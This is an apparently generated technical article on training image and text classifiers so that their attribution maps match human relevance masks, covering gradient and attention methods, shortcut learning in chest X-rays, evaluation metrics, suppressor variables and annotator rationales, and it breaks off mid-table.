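# Training Models So That Attention and Saliency Maps Match the Inputs Known to Matter

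## Attribution maps, known important inputs and how training joins them

An attribution map scores each part of an input by how much it contributed to a model's output. The parts are words in a text and pixels or regions in an image, where the map is usually called a saliency map. Researchers developed these maps to inspect trained models, but they can also be used during training. Someone marks the inputs that should matter, and training adjusts the model until its map agrees with the marks. Much of the literature calls this explanation-guided learning or explanation regularisation. Researchers hope that a model whose map highlights the right evidence also relies on that evidence, and so keeps working when the data change.

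Chest X-rays show why someone might want to train a model this way. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a convolutional network (one that builds up image features from small local filters) on pooled X-rays from two American hospital systems, Mount Sinai in New York and the Clinical Center of the National Institutes of Health (NIH). The network reached an AUC of 0.931 on new images from these two systems, but 0.815 on images from a third system, in Indiana. The AUC is the probability that the model ranks a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is chance. Much of the 0.931 came from the difference in pneumonia rates between the two training systems, where 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images were positive against 1.2% of the NIH images. Ranking patients by hospital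 alone gave an AUC of 0.861.

Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify which hospital a chest X-ray came from, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the images from Mount Sinai and NIH. Its heatmaps highlighted the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left and right. The team then drew training sets from the two hospitals that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each. When the rates were equal, the AUC for detecting pneumonia was 0.739 on images from the training hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana, which was not in the training data. When 9.9% of the Mount Sinai images and 0.1% of the NIH images showed pneumonia, the AUC was 0.899 at the training hospitals and 0.641 in Indiana.

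None of this proves that the pneumonia network itself used the token. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) directly tested whether COVID-19 classifiers used such markers. When they swapped the side markers between a positive and a negative image, the predicted odds of disease shifted with the markers, significantly more than when they swapped random patches of the same size.

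Such a marker is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in general. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) lists better-known examples, such as a copyright tag in the corner of horse pictures and snow behind wolves. An obvious remedy would be to outline the lungs and train the network so that pixels outside the outline get no importance score. That requires a way to score pixels, a reliable outline, and a training objective that connects the scores to the outline.

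### How to score the parts of an input

Write $f(x)$ for the model's score for one class, $x_i$ for part $i$ of the input and $a_i$ for the attribution that part receives. The cheapest attribution is the input gradient, which measures how fast the output moves when part $i$ changes a little:

$$a_i = \left|\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

Input times gradient multiplies each input's value, $x_i$, by its gradient, keeping the sign. For a word, $x_i$ is an embedding (a vector of numbers), so the product is a dot product.

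$$a_i = x_i\,\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

An input's gradient measures how sensitive the output is to it, while its contribution measures how much of the output came from it. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the difference with two investments. Suppose $100,000 goes into the first and $1,000 into the second, and the capital after ten years is $1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, so an extra dollar would return more in the second. The contributions are $105,000 and $10,000, so most of the final capital came from the first. A training method that acts on gradients therefore changes how sensitive the model is to each input, which may differ from how much each input contributed to the output.

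Gradients also fail where the function is flat. A model can depend heavily on a feature and still have a slope near zero at the input in question, because more of the feature would no longer change anything. Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, deal with this by averaging the slope along a straight line from a baseline $x'$, such as a black image, to the input:

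$$a_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The scores then sum exactly to $f(x) - f(x')$, but they depend on the choice of baseline $x'$. If the baseline is a black image, a black pixel gets a score of zero no matter how much the model depends on it being black.

Grad-CAM works on the coarse grid of features in a convolutional network's last layers, and leaves single pixels aside. If $A^k_{uv}$ is the value of feature map $k$ at grid cell $(u,v)$ and $Z$ is the number of cells, then

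$$a_{uv} = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k w_k A^k_{uv}\Big), \qquad w_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{u,v}\frac{\partial f}{\partial A^k_{uv}}$$

The maps look smooth and readable, partly because they are enlarged from a grid that may be only seven cells wide. Each cell also depends on pixels well outside its own square, so a bright cell over a lung can reflect information from the corner of the image.

Perturbation methods do without gradients. They remove a part $p$, put a neutral value in its place, and record the drop:

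$$a_p = f(x) - f(x_{p \to \text{neutral}})$$

Occlusion is the most direct of these measurements, but it is slow because the model has to run again for each part removed. The result also depends on how much is removed at a time. Ancona and colleagues got maps that focused on the main subject only when they removed larger patches. Another problem is that an image with a grey square in it is unlike anything in the training data.

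Attention weights come ready-made. An attention layer, the building block of the transformers behind current language models, forms a weighted average over the input parts, with weights that it computes from a relevance value $e_i$ for each:

$$a_i = \frac{\exp(e_i)}{\sum_j \exp(e_j)}$$

Researchers disagree about whether attention weights count as attributions at all. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of attribution methods, cites work in which quite different attention weights left the prediction nearly the same. A variant, attention rollout, multiplies the weights through all the layers to follow the flow of information from input to output.

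The families often disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. This matters for training because an objective that changes one kind of map may not change the others.

### Where ground-truth importance comes from

Ground-truth importance is importance known independently of the model. It usually takes the form of a relevance mask, an annotation that marks which parts of the input should matter for the correct answer.

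The clearest masks come from data in which the maker planted a cue to the class, because the maker knows exactly which pixels contain it. In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) pasted a small grey square into a random corner of handwritten digits. The shade of the square encoded the digit in training but was random in testing. A plain network reached 99.6% accuracy in training and 55% in testing, compared with 96% in testing on the digits without squares. But planting a cue only establishes which inputs are sufficient to predict the class, and a model may use others. Ross and colleagues also made tiny colour images that obeyed two rules, one about the corner pixels and one about the top row, either of which gave the right class. Their network learned the corner rule every time, so a mask over the top row would have marked pixels that predicted the class but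 that the network didn't rely on. Some planted cues also can't be outlined. For example, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) use a colour cast over the whole image in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, which affects the object as much as the background.

Most masks come from people, who draw outlines or boxes, or highlight the words that justify a label. This takes money and experts' time, so *From Attribution to Action* (2025) lists annotation-free methods and training on justifications written by language models as the main alternatives. People are also imprecise. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) reports a benchmark of 520 X-ray findings in which radiologists marked the single most representative point of each finding. Their points fell inside the reference outline 88.8% of the time, compared with 57.5% at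 best for the peak of a Grad-CAM map. The maps are clearly worse, but the human benchmark is itself wrong more than a tenth of the time.

Even an accurate mask can fail to exclude the clues that mislead a model. In Zech and colleagues' experiment, the token was only the most conspicuous clue to the hospital. On average, 73% of the cells in the network's final grid each identified the hospital with at least 95% certainty. If differences in scanner or image compression affect the whole picture, they affect the lungs too, and a lung mask won't remove them. After training X-ray models with expert masks, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) similarly suspected, in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, that the cause of poor generalisation may not be tied to a particular part of the image.

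A third kind of ground truth comes from recorded behaviour. An eye tracker logs where a radiologist or a reader looks, or a participant moves a mouse over a blurred picture to sharpen the spots needed to answer a question. Nobody has to mark regions by hand, and the recordings capture habits that experts would not think to report. But eye tracking also records a radiologist looking at healthy tissue to rule out disease, and people looking at faces whether or not the task concerns them. It misses a good deal of what people see in their peripheral vision. Mouse tracking is more deliberate, but it leaves out whatever the participant could already make out through the blur.

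### Plausible maps and faithful maps

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning. Work on attribution losses usually defines plausibility more narrowly, as the computable agreement between the map and a human annotation or mask.

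The X-ray case shows the difference between a map that is faithful and one that looks sensible. If a network decides by the token, a map that highlights the token is faithful but looks absurd to a radiologist. A map that highlights the lungs looks sensible but is false, and this is the more dangerous error because nobody will investigate it.

Training can produce this second kind of map. Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, trained a sentiment classifier so that the attention in its top layer matched the words people consider decisive. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, the plausibility of that attention rose from 35.6 to 78.6. They then computed five other attribution maps of the same model. The plausibility of one rose from 59.0 to 64.5, and the rest hardly changed. Training had changed the attention in the top layer,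 where the loss applied, and left the layers below mostly unchanged.

Plausibility is a poor guide to whether a decision is right, even in models that were not trained this way. Chapagai and colleagues measured how strongly the map concentrated on the chest and tested whether this separated correct alarms from false ones at the hospital that supplied the training data. For their convolutional network, the AUC was 0.484, which is about chance. Faithfulness is harder to measure because there is no mask of the inputs a model actually uses. The usual tests remove highly scored inputs and measure how the output changes, but *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) finds that different tests rank the same pair of explanations differently.

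### The training objective

Nearly all the methods share one form. With $\theta$ for the model's weights, $a$ for the attribution map and $m$ for the relevance mask (1 for relevant parts, 0 for the rest), training minimises

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \lambda\, L_{\text{attr}}(a, m)$$

The first term is the ordinary loss for wrong answers. The second, the attribution loss, compares the map with the mask and has weight $\lambda$. *Machine Learning from Explanations* (2025) argues that the gradients of the two terms often conflict and lead the model to a bad compromise.

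An attribution loss can forbid or demand. A penalty loss lowers the scores outside the mask, and a raising loss increases those inside it, either absolutely or as a share of the total. For non-negative scores, simple versions are

$$L_{\text{penalty}} = \sum_i (1-m_i)\,a_i^2, \qquad L_{\text{raising}} = -\log\frac{\sum_i m_i a_i}{\sum_i a_i}$$

Ross and colleagues considered penalizing input gradients on irrelevant inputs and raising them on relevant ones, and chose the penalty. The gradient on an irrelevant input should be zero, but nobody knows in advance how large it should be on a relevant one, and it should often be small when the model is confident. The two losses are also sensitive to different mistakes in the mask. If an annotator leaves out a region that matters, the penalty discourages the model from using good evidence. If the box is too large, a loss that raises gradients inside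 it rewards the model for using any background it contains.

Training a gradient-based map has a technical cost. To improve any loss, the procedure needs the derivative of that loss with respect to each weight $\theta_j$. Here the loss already contains a derivative, the one with respect to the input, so differentiating it gives a gradient of a gradient:

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial \theta_j}\left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\right)^2 = 2\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\,\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial \theta_j\,\partial x_i}$$

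In a linear model $f = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ where $x_2$ is the shortcut, the input gradient for $x_2$ is $w_2$. The penalty is $w_2^2$ and its derivative is $2w_2$, so each gradient step on the penalty shrinks $w_2$. In a deep network, the input gradient depends on many weights and on the input, so training needs a second backward pass through the first, which takes more time and memory. Penalizing Grad-CAM maps also requires this second pass, because their channel weights $w_k$ are gradients. Penalizing attention weights doesn't, because the model computes them in the forward pass.

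Attention weights also differ from gradients in that the weights of one attention step sum to one. If three words have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and training lifts the last to 0.6, the other two must share 0.4. Within a single step, raising the total weight inside the mask is therefore the same as lowering the total outside it. Gradients have no fixed total. Doubling all the class scores doubles every input gradient but leaves the predicted class unchanged, so a loss that simply rewards large gradients on the relevant inputs can improve without changing what the model relies on. Losses meant to raise gradients on those inputs therefore usually use shares or rankings. Ferreira and colleagues used different targets for the two kinds of map. For attention, they divided the human mask by the number of highlighted words so that it too summed to one, and for input times gradient they left it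 as zeros and ones. The total of integrated gradients is fixed by the change in output, but negative scores can offset positive ones, so one part of the input can gain influence without another losing it.

### A better explanation or a better model

*A survey on Concept-based Approaches For Model Improvement* (2024) lists two reasons for adding an attribution loss, to make the model more interpretable and to improve its performance. A radiologist who has to check a diagnosis wants interpretability, while a hospital that buys a classifier trained elsewhere wants performance. The natural test for the hospital is out-of-distribution accuracy, which is accuracy on data whose regularities differ from those of the training set.

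Training a model's attribution map to match the inputs known to matter does not ensure that the model predicts well when a shortcut fails. Dembinsky and colleagues put pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds, added several kinds of shortcut, and tested on images where the shortcut no longer predicted the label. Attribution losses increased the clothing's average share of the map's total importance by up to 14 percentage points, but raised accuracy by at most 1.6 points. They also used the same masks without an attribution loss, by training the network on additional copies of the images that showed only the clothing, which raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points.

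## How the match between a map and the known answer is scored

Researchers check the result of an attribution loss in two ways. They compare the trained model's maps with relevance masks, which measures plausibility, or they change the input and record how the output changes, which tests faithfulness. Each method has several versions, and a map can score well on one and badly on another.

### Agreement with a mask

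Suppose an image has six regions with scores of 0.5, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05, and the mask marks regions 1 and 3 as relevant. The pointing game checks whether the highest score lies inside the mask. Region 1 has the highest score, so this map counts as a hit. The other five scores make no difference as long as they stay below 0.5. The final result is the share of images that are hits. Arras, Osman and Samek (2020) note in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* that always pointing to the centre of a photograph does well at this game, because the subject is often there.

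The energy pointing game uses the whole map. It is the share of the positive scores that falls inside the mask, where $a_i^+$ is the score of part $i$ with negative values set to zero:

$$\text{energy} = \frac{\sum_i m_i\,a_i^+}{\sum_i a_i^+} = \frac{0.5 + 0.1}{1} = 0.6$$

The energy ignores how importance is spread within the mask. A map with 0.6 on region 1 and nothing on region 3 would also get 0.6, although it misses half of the relevant evidence. The energy also excludes negative scores, so a background that counts strongly against the class does not lower the result. Finally, it depends on mask size. A map with equal scores everywhere gets 0.33 in this example, and would get 0.9 if the mask covered 90% of the image.

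Intersection over union (IoU) uses a threshold to turn the map into a selection, then divides the number of parts in both the selection and the mask by the number in either. Selecting the top two regions gives regions 1 and 2. Only region 1 is in the mask, and the selection and mask cover three regions between them, so the IoU is 1/3. Selecting only region 1 gives 1/2, and so does selecting every region with a score of at least 0.1. The result depends on the threshold, which Rao, Böhle and colleagues (2023), in *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations*, choose on held-out images. IoU ignores the sizes of the scores once they pass the threshold. It also favours maps that fill the whole object, even though a classifier might need only a bird's beak.

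For text, researchers usually report precision, the share of selected words that are relevant, and recall, the share of relevant words that are selected. F1 combines them as $2PR/(P+R)$. If the six regions were words and the top two were selected, all three measures would be 1/2. Selecting all six words would raise recall to 1 but lower precision to 1/3, so recall alone is easy to inflate. Like IoU, these measures don't reflect how strongly the map scores each selected word.

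Rank correlation suits annotations that come in degrees, such as how long people looked at each region. It compares the order of the scores with the order of the annotations, and runs from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. If the mask in the example is treated as a ranking with ties, the correlation is 0.53. Because the measure ignores the size of the scores, a map with 99% of its importance on one region can get the same result as a nearly flat one. The order of the irrelevant regions also affects the result, although it may not matter to anyone.

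### Removing inputs and measuring the output

Faithfulness tests don't need a mask. In the deletion test, the researcher removes parts of the input one by one, starting with the highest-scoring, and plots the model's confidence in its answer. If the map is faithful, confidence should fall quickly, so a small area under the curve is good. The insertion test starts from a blank or blurred image and restores the parts in the same order. Confidence should then rise quickly, so a large area is good.

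The usual tests for text remove or keep a whole set of words at once. With $r$ for the highest-scored words,

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = f(x) - f(x \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = f(x) - f(r)$$

Suppose a model is 90% confident that a film review is positive. Its confidence falls to 30% without the word "superb" and to 85% with only that word. Comprehensiveness is the first drop, 0.6, and higher is better. Sufficiency is the second drop, 0.05, and despite its name, lower is better.

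Both numbers can mislead when evidence is redundant. If the review also contains "wonderful" and either word is enough for the model's answer, removing "superb" changes nothing, so its comprehensiveness is zero even though the model would give the same answer from "superb" alone. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021), Zhou, Booth and colleagues raise this objection to tests that remove inputs one at a time, because whichever word is removed first seems not to matter.

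More generally, these tests, like occlusion, give the model inputs of a kind it never saw in training. Its confidence may drop because the picture is damaged, regardless of what evidence the missing pixels contained. One remedy is to remove the highest-scored pixels from every training image, train a new network on the altered images, and measure how much accuracy it loses. *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2019) did this with CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, removing between 10% and 90% of the pixels. The area under the accuracy curve, where lower is better, was 0.5568 for input gradients, no better than the 0.5562 for pixels removed at random, and 0.5428 for integrated gradients.

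But the retrained network is a different model from the one the map describes. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a model that uses only feature $x_1$. If a retrained model can reach the same accuracy with $x_2$, the test will wrongly reject a map that highlights $x_1$.

### Test sets with a known answer

Arras and colleagues avoided altering inputs by building CLEVR-XAI, a test set in which they knew where in each image the answer was. It has 10,000 computer-rendered scenes, each with three to ten coloured shapes on a plain grey surface, and questions about them. For the 39,761 simple questions, such as what material the tiny cyan sphere is made of, the mask is the exact outline of one object. Another 100,000 complex questions involve counting, comparison or position and have several masks, from strict to generous. Since each scene comes with several questions, a map that highlights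 every object will score poorly.

The trained network answered 98.2% of the simple questions correctly, and only the maps for those answers were scored. The best method was layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score back through the network and divides it at each layer according to what each unit contributed. Guided backpropagation, also in the comparison, is a gradient method that discards negative values during the backward pass. The "top pixels" column gives the share of the highest-scored pixels that fall inside the mask, counting as many pixels as the mask contains.

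| Method | Energy on the target object | Top pixels on the target | Energy on all objects | Energy on the target, large targets only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.97 | 0.80 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Input gradient | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.82 |
| Input times gradient | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.77 |
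| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.29 |

Integrated gradients put 97% of their importance on objects of some kind, so their errors were mostly on the wrong object. Grad-CAM did worst, and its coarse grid is probably part of the reason, since its share of top pixels on the target rose from 0.17 to 0.55 when the target was large. These figures are favourable because Arras and colleagues tried several variants of each method and kept the one that scored best on the test itself. Integrated gradients would have scored 0.27 with the black baseline that the method's inventors chose.

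The test assumes that the network uses the object in the question. Arras and colleagues checked this with questions about colour, which the network can answer only from the object itself. The LRP score hardly changed, at 0.87. However, the masks leave out shadows, which might help the network recognise a shape.

The ranking on CLEVR-XAI contradicts an earlier test, which replaced a network's trained weights with random ones and checked whether its maps changed. Guided backpropagation failed that test, while input gradients and Grad-CAM passed, yet it scored higher than both on CLEVR-XAI. Passing the earlier test shows that a map depends on the trained weights, but the map may still highlight the wrong place.

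Zhou and colleagues made sure that the model had to use a planted feature. They took photographs of two similar bird species and reassigned the labels by coin flip, so nothing in the original pictures predicted the label. They then altered the images with a positive label, for example by adding a watermark, a blur or a change of hue. Any network that was right much more than half the time had to be using the alteration. Of 100 networks, 70 reached an accuracy above 95%, and a correct map for these should have placed nearly all the importance in the altered region. The best method was SHAP, which estimates how much the output changes on average when a part of the image is added to different combinations of the other parts. On average, it placed 69% of the importance in altered regions that covered 40% of the image.

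The masks also cover the place where a watermark would have been, because a network can use a watermark's absence to classify an image as negative. The maps generally reflected a watermark's presence better than its absence.

For text, Zhou and colleagues gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. The model was more than 97% accurate, which was only possible by using the articles. Yet the articles received just 8.6% of the attention, barely more than their 7.9% share of the words. In a variant, only the articles in the first half of a review matched the label. The attention on these articles varied widely across 11 training runs, with a mean of 15.9% and a standard deviation of 25.7 percentage points, although every run was more than 97% accurate.

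The coin flips matter because a network may not use a planted feature. The network trained by Ross and colleagues did not use the rule about the top row, and the one in *AttributionLab* (2023) reached 100% training accuracy using the informative objects at the edge of the image but none of those in the centre.

One way around this is to set a network's weights by hand. *XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) does this for small networks, so that each has a single known behaviour. In one network, a yes-or-no input cancels the effect of a numerical one, much as knowing that a patient has taken a fever-reducing drug makes a normal temperature uninformative. If a map is wrong here, the attribution method must be at fault. The tests exposed a discrepancy in how a popular software library implements one such method. But nobody would build a useful image classifier this way, and a method that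 works on these networks may still fail on trained ones.

Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, measure the true importance of each input from the trained model's own outputs. They extend an earlier test that uses computer-generated birds made of separate parts. To find the true importance of the wings, for example, a program redraws the bird without them and the change in the model's output is recorded. Redrawing the scene avoids covering the wings with a grey square, which could itself affect the output. They applied this idea to black-and-white images, tables and time series, and found significant limitations in nine common methods. But their definition of true importance has the same weakness as the deletion test. If the beak and the wings are each enough to identify the bird, removing either one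 changes nothing, so both get an importance of zero.

### Importance on uninformative inputs

Other experiments add something useless to the images. Kim and colleagues replaced the top left corner of every CIFAR-10 training image with the same 10×10-pixel patch of random pixels. The patch could not help to tell the classes apart, and the network's accuracy hardly changed. The input gradients on the patch were still clearly above zero, and most of the other methods they tested also gave it noticeable importance.

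Kim and colleagues conclude that such maps can be untruthful, but that depends on what the map is supposed to measure. A patch that never varies acts like a constant added to the model's score, and ordinary training need not reduce its weight to zero. Altering the patch might well change the output, and the gradient correctly measures that sensitivity. But the gradient is a poor guide to which pixels help separate the classes, which is what many readers will think a saliency map shows.

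Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, compared networks that had learned to rely on a watermark with networks that had not. They trained three groups of networks to tell cats from dogs in photographs. In the first group's photographs, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark. In the second group's, half of each class had it, and in the third group's, none did. The first group had an AUC of 0.92 on similar images, but 0.79 when the watermark was equally common in both classes. The second group scored 0.89 on both kinds of test image, so it had not learned the shortcut.

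The maps barely reflected this difference. With five attribution methods, the watermarked area received about twice the average importance per pixel whenever a watermark was present, however the network had been trained. The watermark's presence in the test image explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the area's importance, and whether the training watermark had been informative or evenly split explained only 2% to 3%. Clark and colleagues conclude that the maps mostly follow conspicuous features, such as brightness and sharp edges.

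Some of that importance may have been accurate, because the watermark did affect the networks that had never seen one. Their AUC was 0.87 instead of 0.90 when half the test images had a watermark. But this can't explain why a network that depends on the watermark and one that has learned to ignore it have nearly the same map. If maps are this insensitive, an attribution loss could move importance away from a watermark without making the model rely on it much less, and a high agreement score wouldn't reveal that reliance.

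### Inputs that cancel noise

Masks have a problem of their own, which Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, regard as fundamental. A good model may need an input that has no statistical relation to the label, because it cancels noise in another input that does. Such an input is a suppressor variable. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, work through a case with two inputs. The label $z$ is either 1 or −1, and $\eta$ is random noise:

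$$x_1 = z + \eta, \qquad x_2 = \eta, \qquad f(x) = x_1 - x_2 = z$$

Suppose the label is −1 and the noise is 3, so that $x_1 = 2$ and $x_2 = 3$. A model that uses only the sign of $x_1$ gets the label wrong, while the difference $x_1 - x_2$ gives the correct value, −1. $x_2$ contains only noise, so it can't predict the label on its own. Yet the gradients of $f$ with respect to $x_1$ and $x_2$ are 1 and −1, so a gradient map gives the two inputs equal importance.

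An annotator who knows that $x_2$ is unrelated to the label would leave it out of the mask. The perfect model then gets a mediocre agreement score. A strong enough penalty loss drives the weight on $x_2$ to zero, which lowers accuracy from 100% to 84% if the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of one.

The deletion test doesn't settle the matter, because setting $x_2$ to zero in the example changes the answer from −1 to 2 and so makes $x_2$ look important. Wilming and colleagues show that this is general. If the noise in the two inputs has correlation $c$ and standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$, the best linear model gives them weights in the ratio

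$$\frac{w_2}{w_1} = -c\,\frac{s_1}{s_2}$$

so $x_2$ gets some weight whenever the noise is correlated at all.

Haufe and colleagues give the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure depends on age, so a model needs the patient's age to interpret the reading. Lighting or weather could have the same role in photographs. Haufe and colleagues propose that an attribution method should assign importance to an input only if the input is statistically associated with the label. Gradients, integrated gradients, LRP and common versions of SHAP all fail this requirement.

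One reply is that the requirement is wrong, because the map correctly describes the model. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that attributions can describe either the model or the data, and that the application should determine which. The model above computes $x_1 - x_2$, so a map that is true to the model must include $x_2$. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues likewise want an explanation to describe what influences the prediction, even if that is a spurious correlation.

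Haufe and colleagues answer that it is unclear what "using" an input means here. If the noise itself rises from 3 to 5, both inputs rise by 2 and the output stays at −1. In that sense, the output does not depend on $x_2$. But if someone edits the recorded value of $x_2$ from 3 to 5 and leaves $x_1$ unchanged, the output drops to −3. Most attribution methods measure the effect of such an edit.

Another reply is to change the attribution method, for example to one that scores each input by its covariance with the model's output. That covariance is zero for $x_2$ in the example. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, object that scoring inputs one at a time misses those that are informative only in combination. For example, if the label is 1 exactly when two coin flips differ, neither flip predicts the label by itself.

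Martin and Haufe's own method accounts for combinations but requires a diagram of what causes what. In their example, a patient eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes. Both diabetes and carbohydrates raise the glucose reading, so a high reading is weaker evidence of diabetes after a large breakfast. Ordinary Shapley values, which SHAP approximates, therefore link a large breakfast to a lower chance of diabetes. With the causal diagram, breakfast gets an importance of zero. This works for three variables, but such a diagram would probably be hard to draw for the pixels of an X-ray.

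It is also unclear how much suppressors matter for ordinary images. Clark and colleagues reasoned that if networks learn to subtract an uninformative watermark, networks trained with the watermark split evenly across classes should give it more importance than networks trained without it, but they gave it less.

A map that is true to the model seems the right choice for removing a shortcut, since a shortcut only does harm if the model depends on it. But a shortcut and a suppressor can look the same on such a map, and a penalty loss reduces the model's use of both. The annotator can tell which of them belongs in the mask only by knowing the data.

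### Whether the map or the model is at fault

A map with an energy of 0.6 has 40% of its importance outside the mask. The score is the same whether the model uses the background and the map is correct, or the model uses the object and the map is wrong. The score also varied with the network's confidence on CLEVR-XAI, where the energy of the LRP maps rose from 0.85 to 0.90 when Arras and colleagues kept only answers with a probability above 0.99999, perhaps because a less confident network spreads its attention over several objects.

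Researchers can test whether a model relies on the background by changing it and seeing whether the answer changes, as DeGrave and colleagues did when they swapped the markers on X-rays. To test the attribution method that produces the map, Zhou and colleagues recommend first training a model that is certain to use a known feature, then checking that the method finds it.

Training with an attribution loss optimises the same map that the researcher scores. That map may therefore improve while other maps hardly change, as in the sentiment classifier of Ferreira and colleagues.

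A trained model should therefore also be scored with an attribution method that played no part in its training and has little in common with the one that did. Arras and colleagues describe Grad-CAM as close to input times gradient, computed at the last convolutional layer with the gradients averaged, so the scores for both may improve together just because the calculations are similar. Occlusion is a better check on either method because it uses only the model's outputs, although it brings back the problem of unfamiliar inputs.

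If the second map fails to improve, that isn't conclusive either. Sarpong and Commey cite a proof that no attribution method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements at once, so some disagreement between methods is unavoidable. The evidence that the model itself has changed is strongest when unrelated maps improve together and edits outside the mask affect the answer less than they did before training.

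## Rationales and supervised attention in text since 2007

Researchers trained text classifiers on marked evidence well before deep networks became standard. Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007), in *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, asked annotators to highlight the phrases that justified a label, and called these phrases rationales. Their guidelines gave "the romance was enchanting" as an example. The data were 2,000 film reviews, half positive and half negative. One of the three researchers marked 1,800 of them, typically with eight or nine rationales each.

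### A classifier that must be less sure without the evidence

The classifier was a linear support vector machine. It gives each word in the vocabulary a weight, adds up the weights of the words in a review, and calls the review positive if the total is above zero. For every rationale, Zaidan and colleagues made a copy of the review without that phrase. With $w$ for the weights, $x$ for the review, $v$ for the copy and $y$ for the label (1 or −1), training had to satisfy

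$$y\,(w\cdot x - w\cdot v) \ \ge\ \mu\,(1-\xi), \qquad \xi \ge 0$$

The classifier must assign the correct label to the full review with more confidence than to the copy, by a margin $\mu$. The slack $\xi$ allows exceptions, which the training objective penalizes. If "superb" adds 0.3 to the score of a positive review and the margin is 0.5, the constraint pushes its weight up.

The left side is the comprehensiveness of the rationale, measured on the raw score, and equals the sum of input times gradient over the deleted words. The constraint therefore works like a raising loss that stops once the rationale is important enough. In a linear model, unlike in a deep network, a word can't gain importance on the map unless the model relies on it more.

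Adding rationales to 1,600 training reviews raised accuracy on 200 held-out reviews from 88.5% to 92.2%. With rationales for only half of the training reviews, accuracy was 91.7%. Three of the four people whom Zaidan and colleagues timed took roughly twice as long to mark rationales and a label as to give the label alone. Annotating 800 reviews with rationales therefore takes about as long as labeling 1,600 without them, and it gave slightly higher accuracy (89.3% versus 88.5%).

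The rationales left out useful evidence. A classifier trained only on the highlighted phrases did worse than one trained only on the rest of the text. Annotators also often left out phrases that others would have marked. Their averages ranged from 5 phrases per review to more than 11. The most thorough annotator marked 80% of the phrases that the least thorough one had marked, but the least thorough marked only 40% of the most thorough one's phrases.

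Zaidan and Eisner (2008), in *Modeling Annotators*, replaced the constraint with a statistical model of how an annotator who knows the right weights chooses what to highlight. *Automatically Generating Annotator Rationales to Improve Sentiment Classification* (2010) reported that rationales produced by a program helped as much as human ones. For sentiment, at least, much of the benefit may come from knowing which words express an opinion, and that doesn't require a person to read each review.

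### Training attention weights towards a target

Neural networks made the linear constraint obsolete, but from about 2016 many of them had attention weights that training could adjust directly. The first large experiments were in translation. Translation networks of that time produced one word at a time, and their attention weights determined which source words they drew on for each. These weights were a poor match for the true correspondence between words. Older statistical programs called aligners did better, partly because they had access to the finished translation, while a network's attention weights were set before the next word was produced.

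Liu, Utiyama and colleagues (2016), in *Neural Machine Translation with Supervised Attention*, ran an aligner over the training sentences and used its output as the target. If the aligner linked a word to several source words, each got an equal share. The attribution loss that worked best was the cross-entropy between the target shares $d_i$ and the attention weights $a_i$. Other researchers use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

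$$L_{\text{CE}} = -\sum_i d_i \log a_i, \qquad L_{\text{KL}} = \sum_i d_i \log\frac{d_i}{a_i}$$

The two differ only by a constant that depends on the target, so they train the network in the same way.

Take the four-word review "the acting was superb", in which an annotator has marked "acting" and "superb". Each marked word gets a target of 0.5. Attention comes from a relevance value for each word, and the derivative of the cross-entropy with respect to that value is $a_i - d_i$. Training moves the value in the opposite direction:

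| | the | acting | was | superb |
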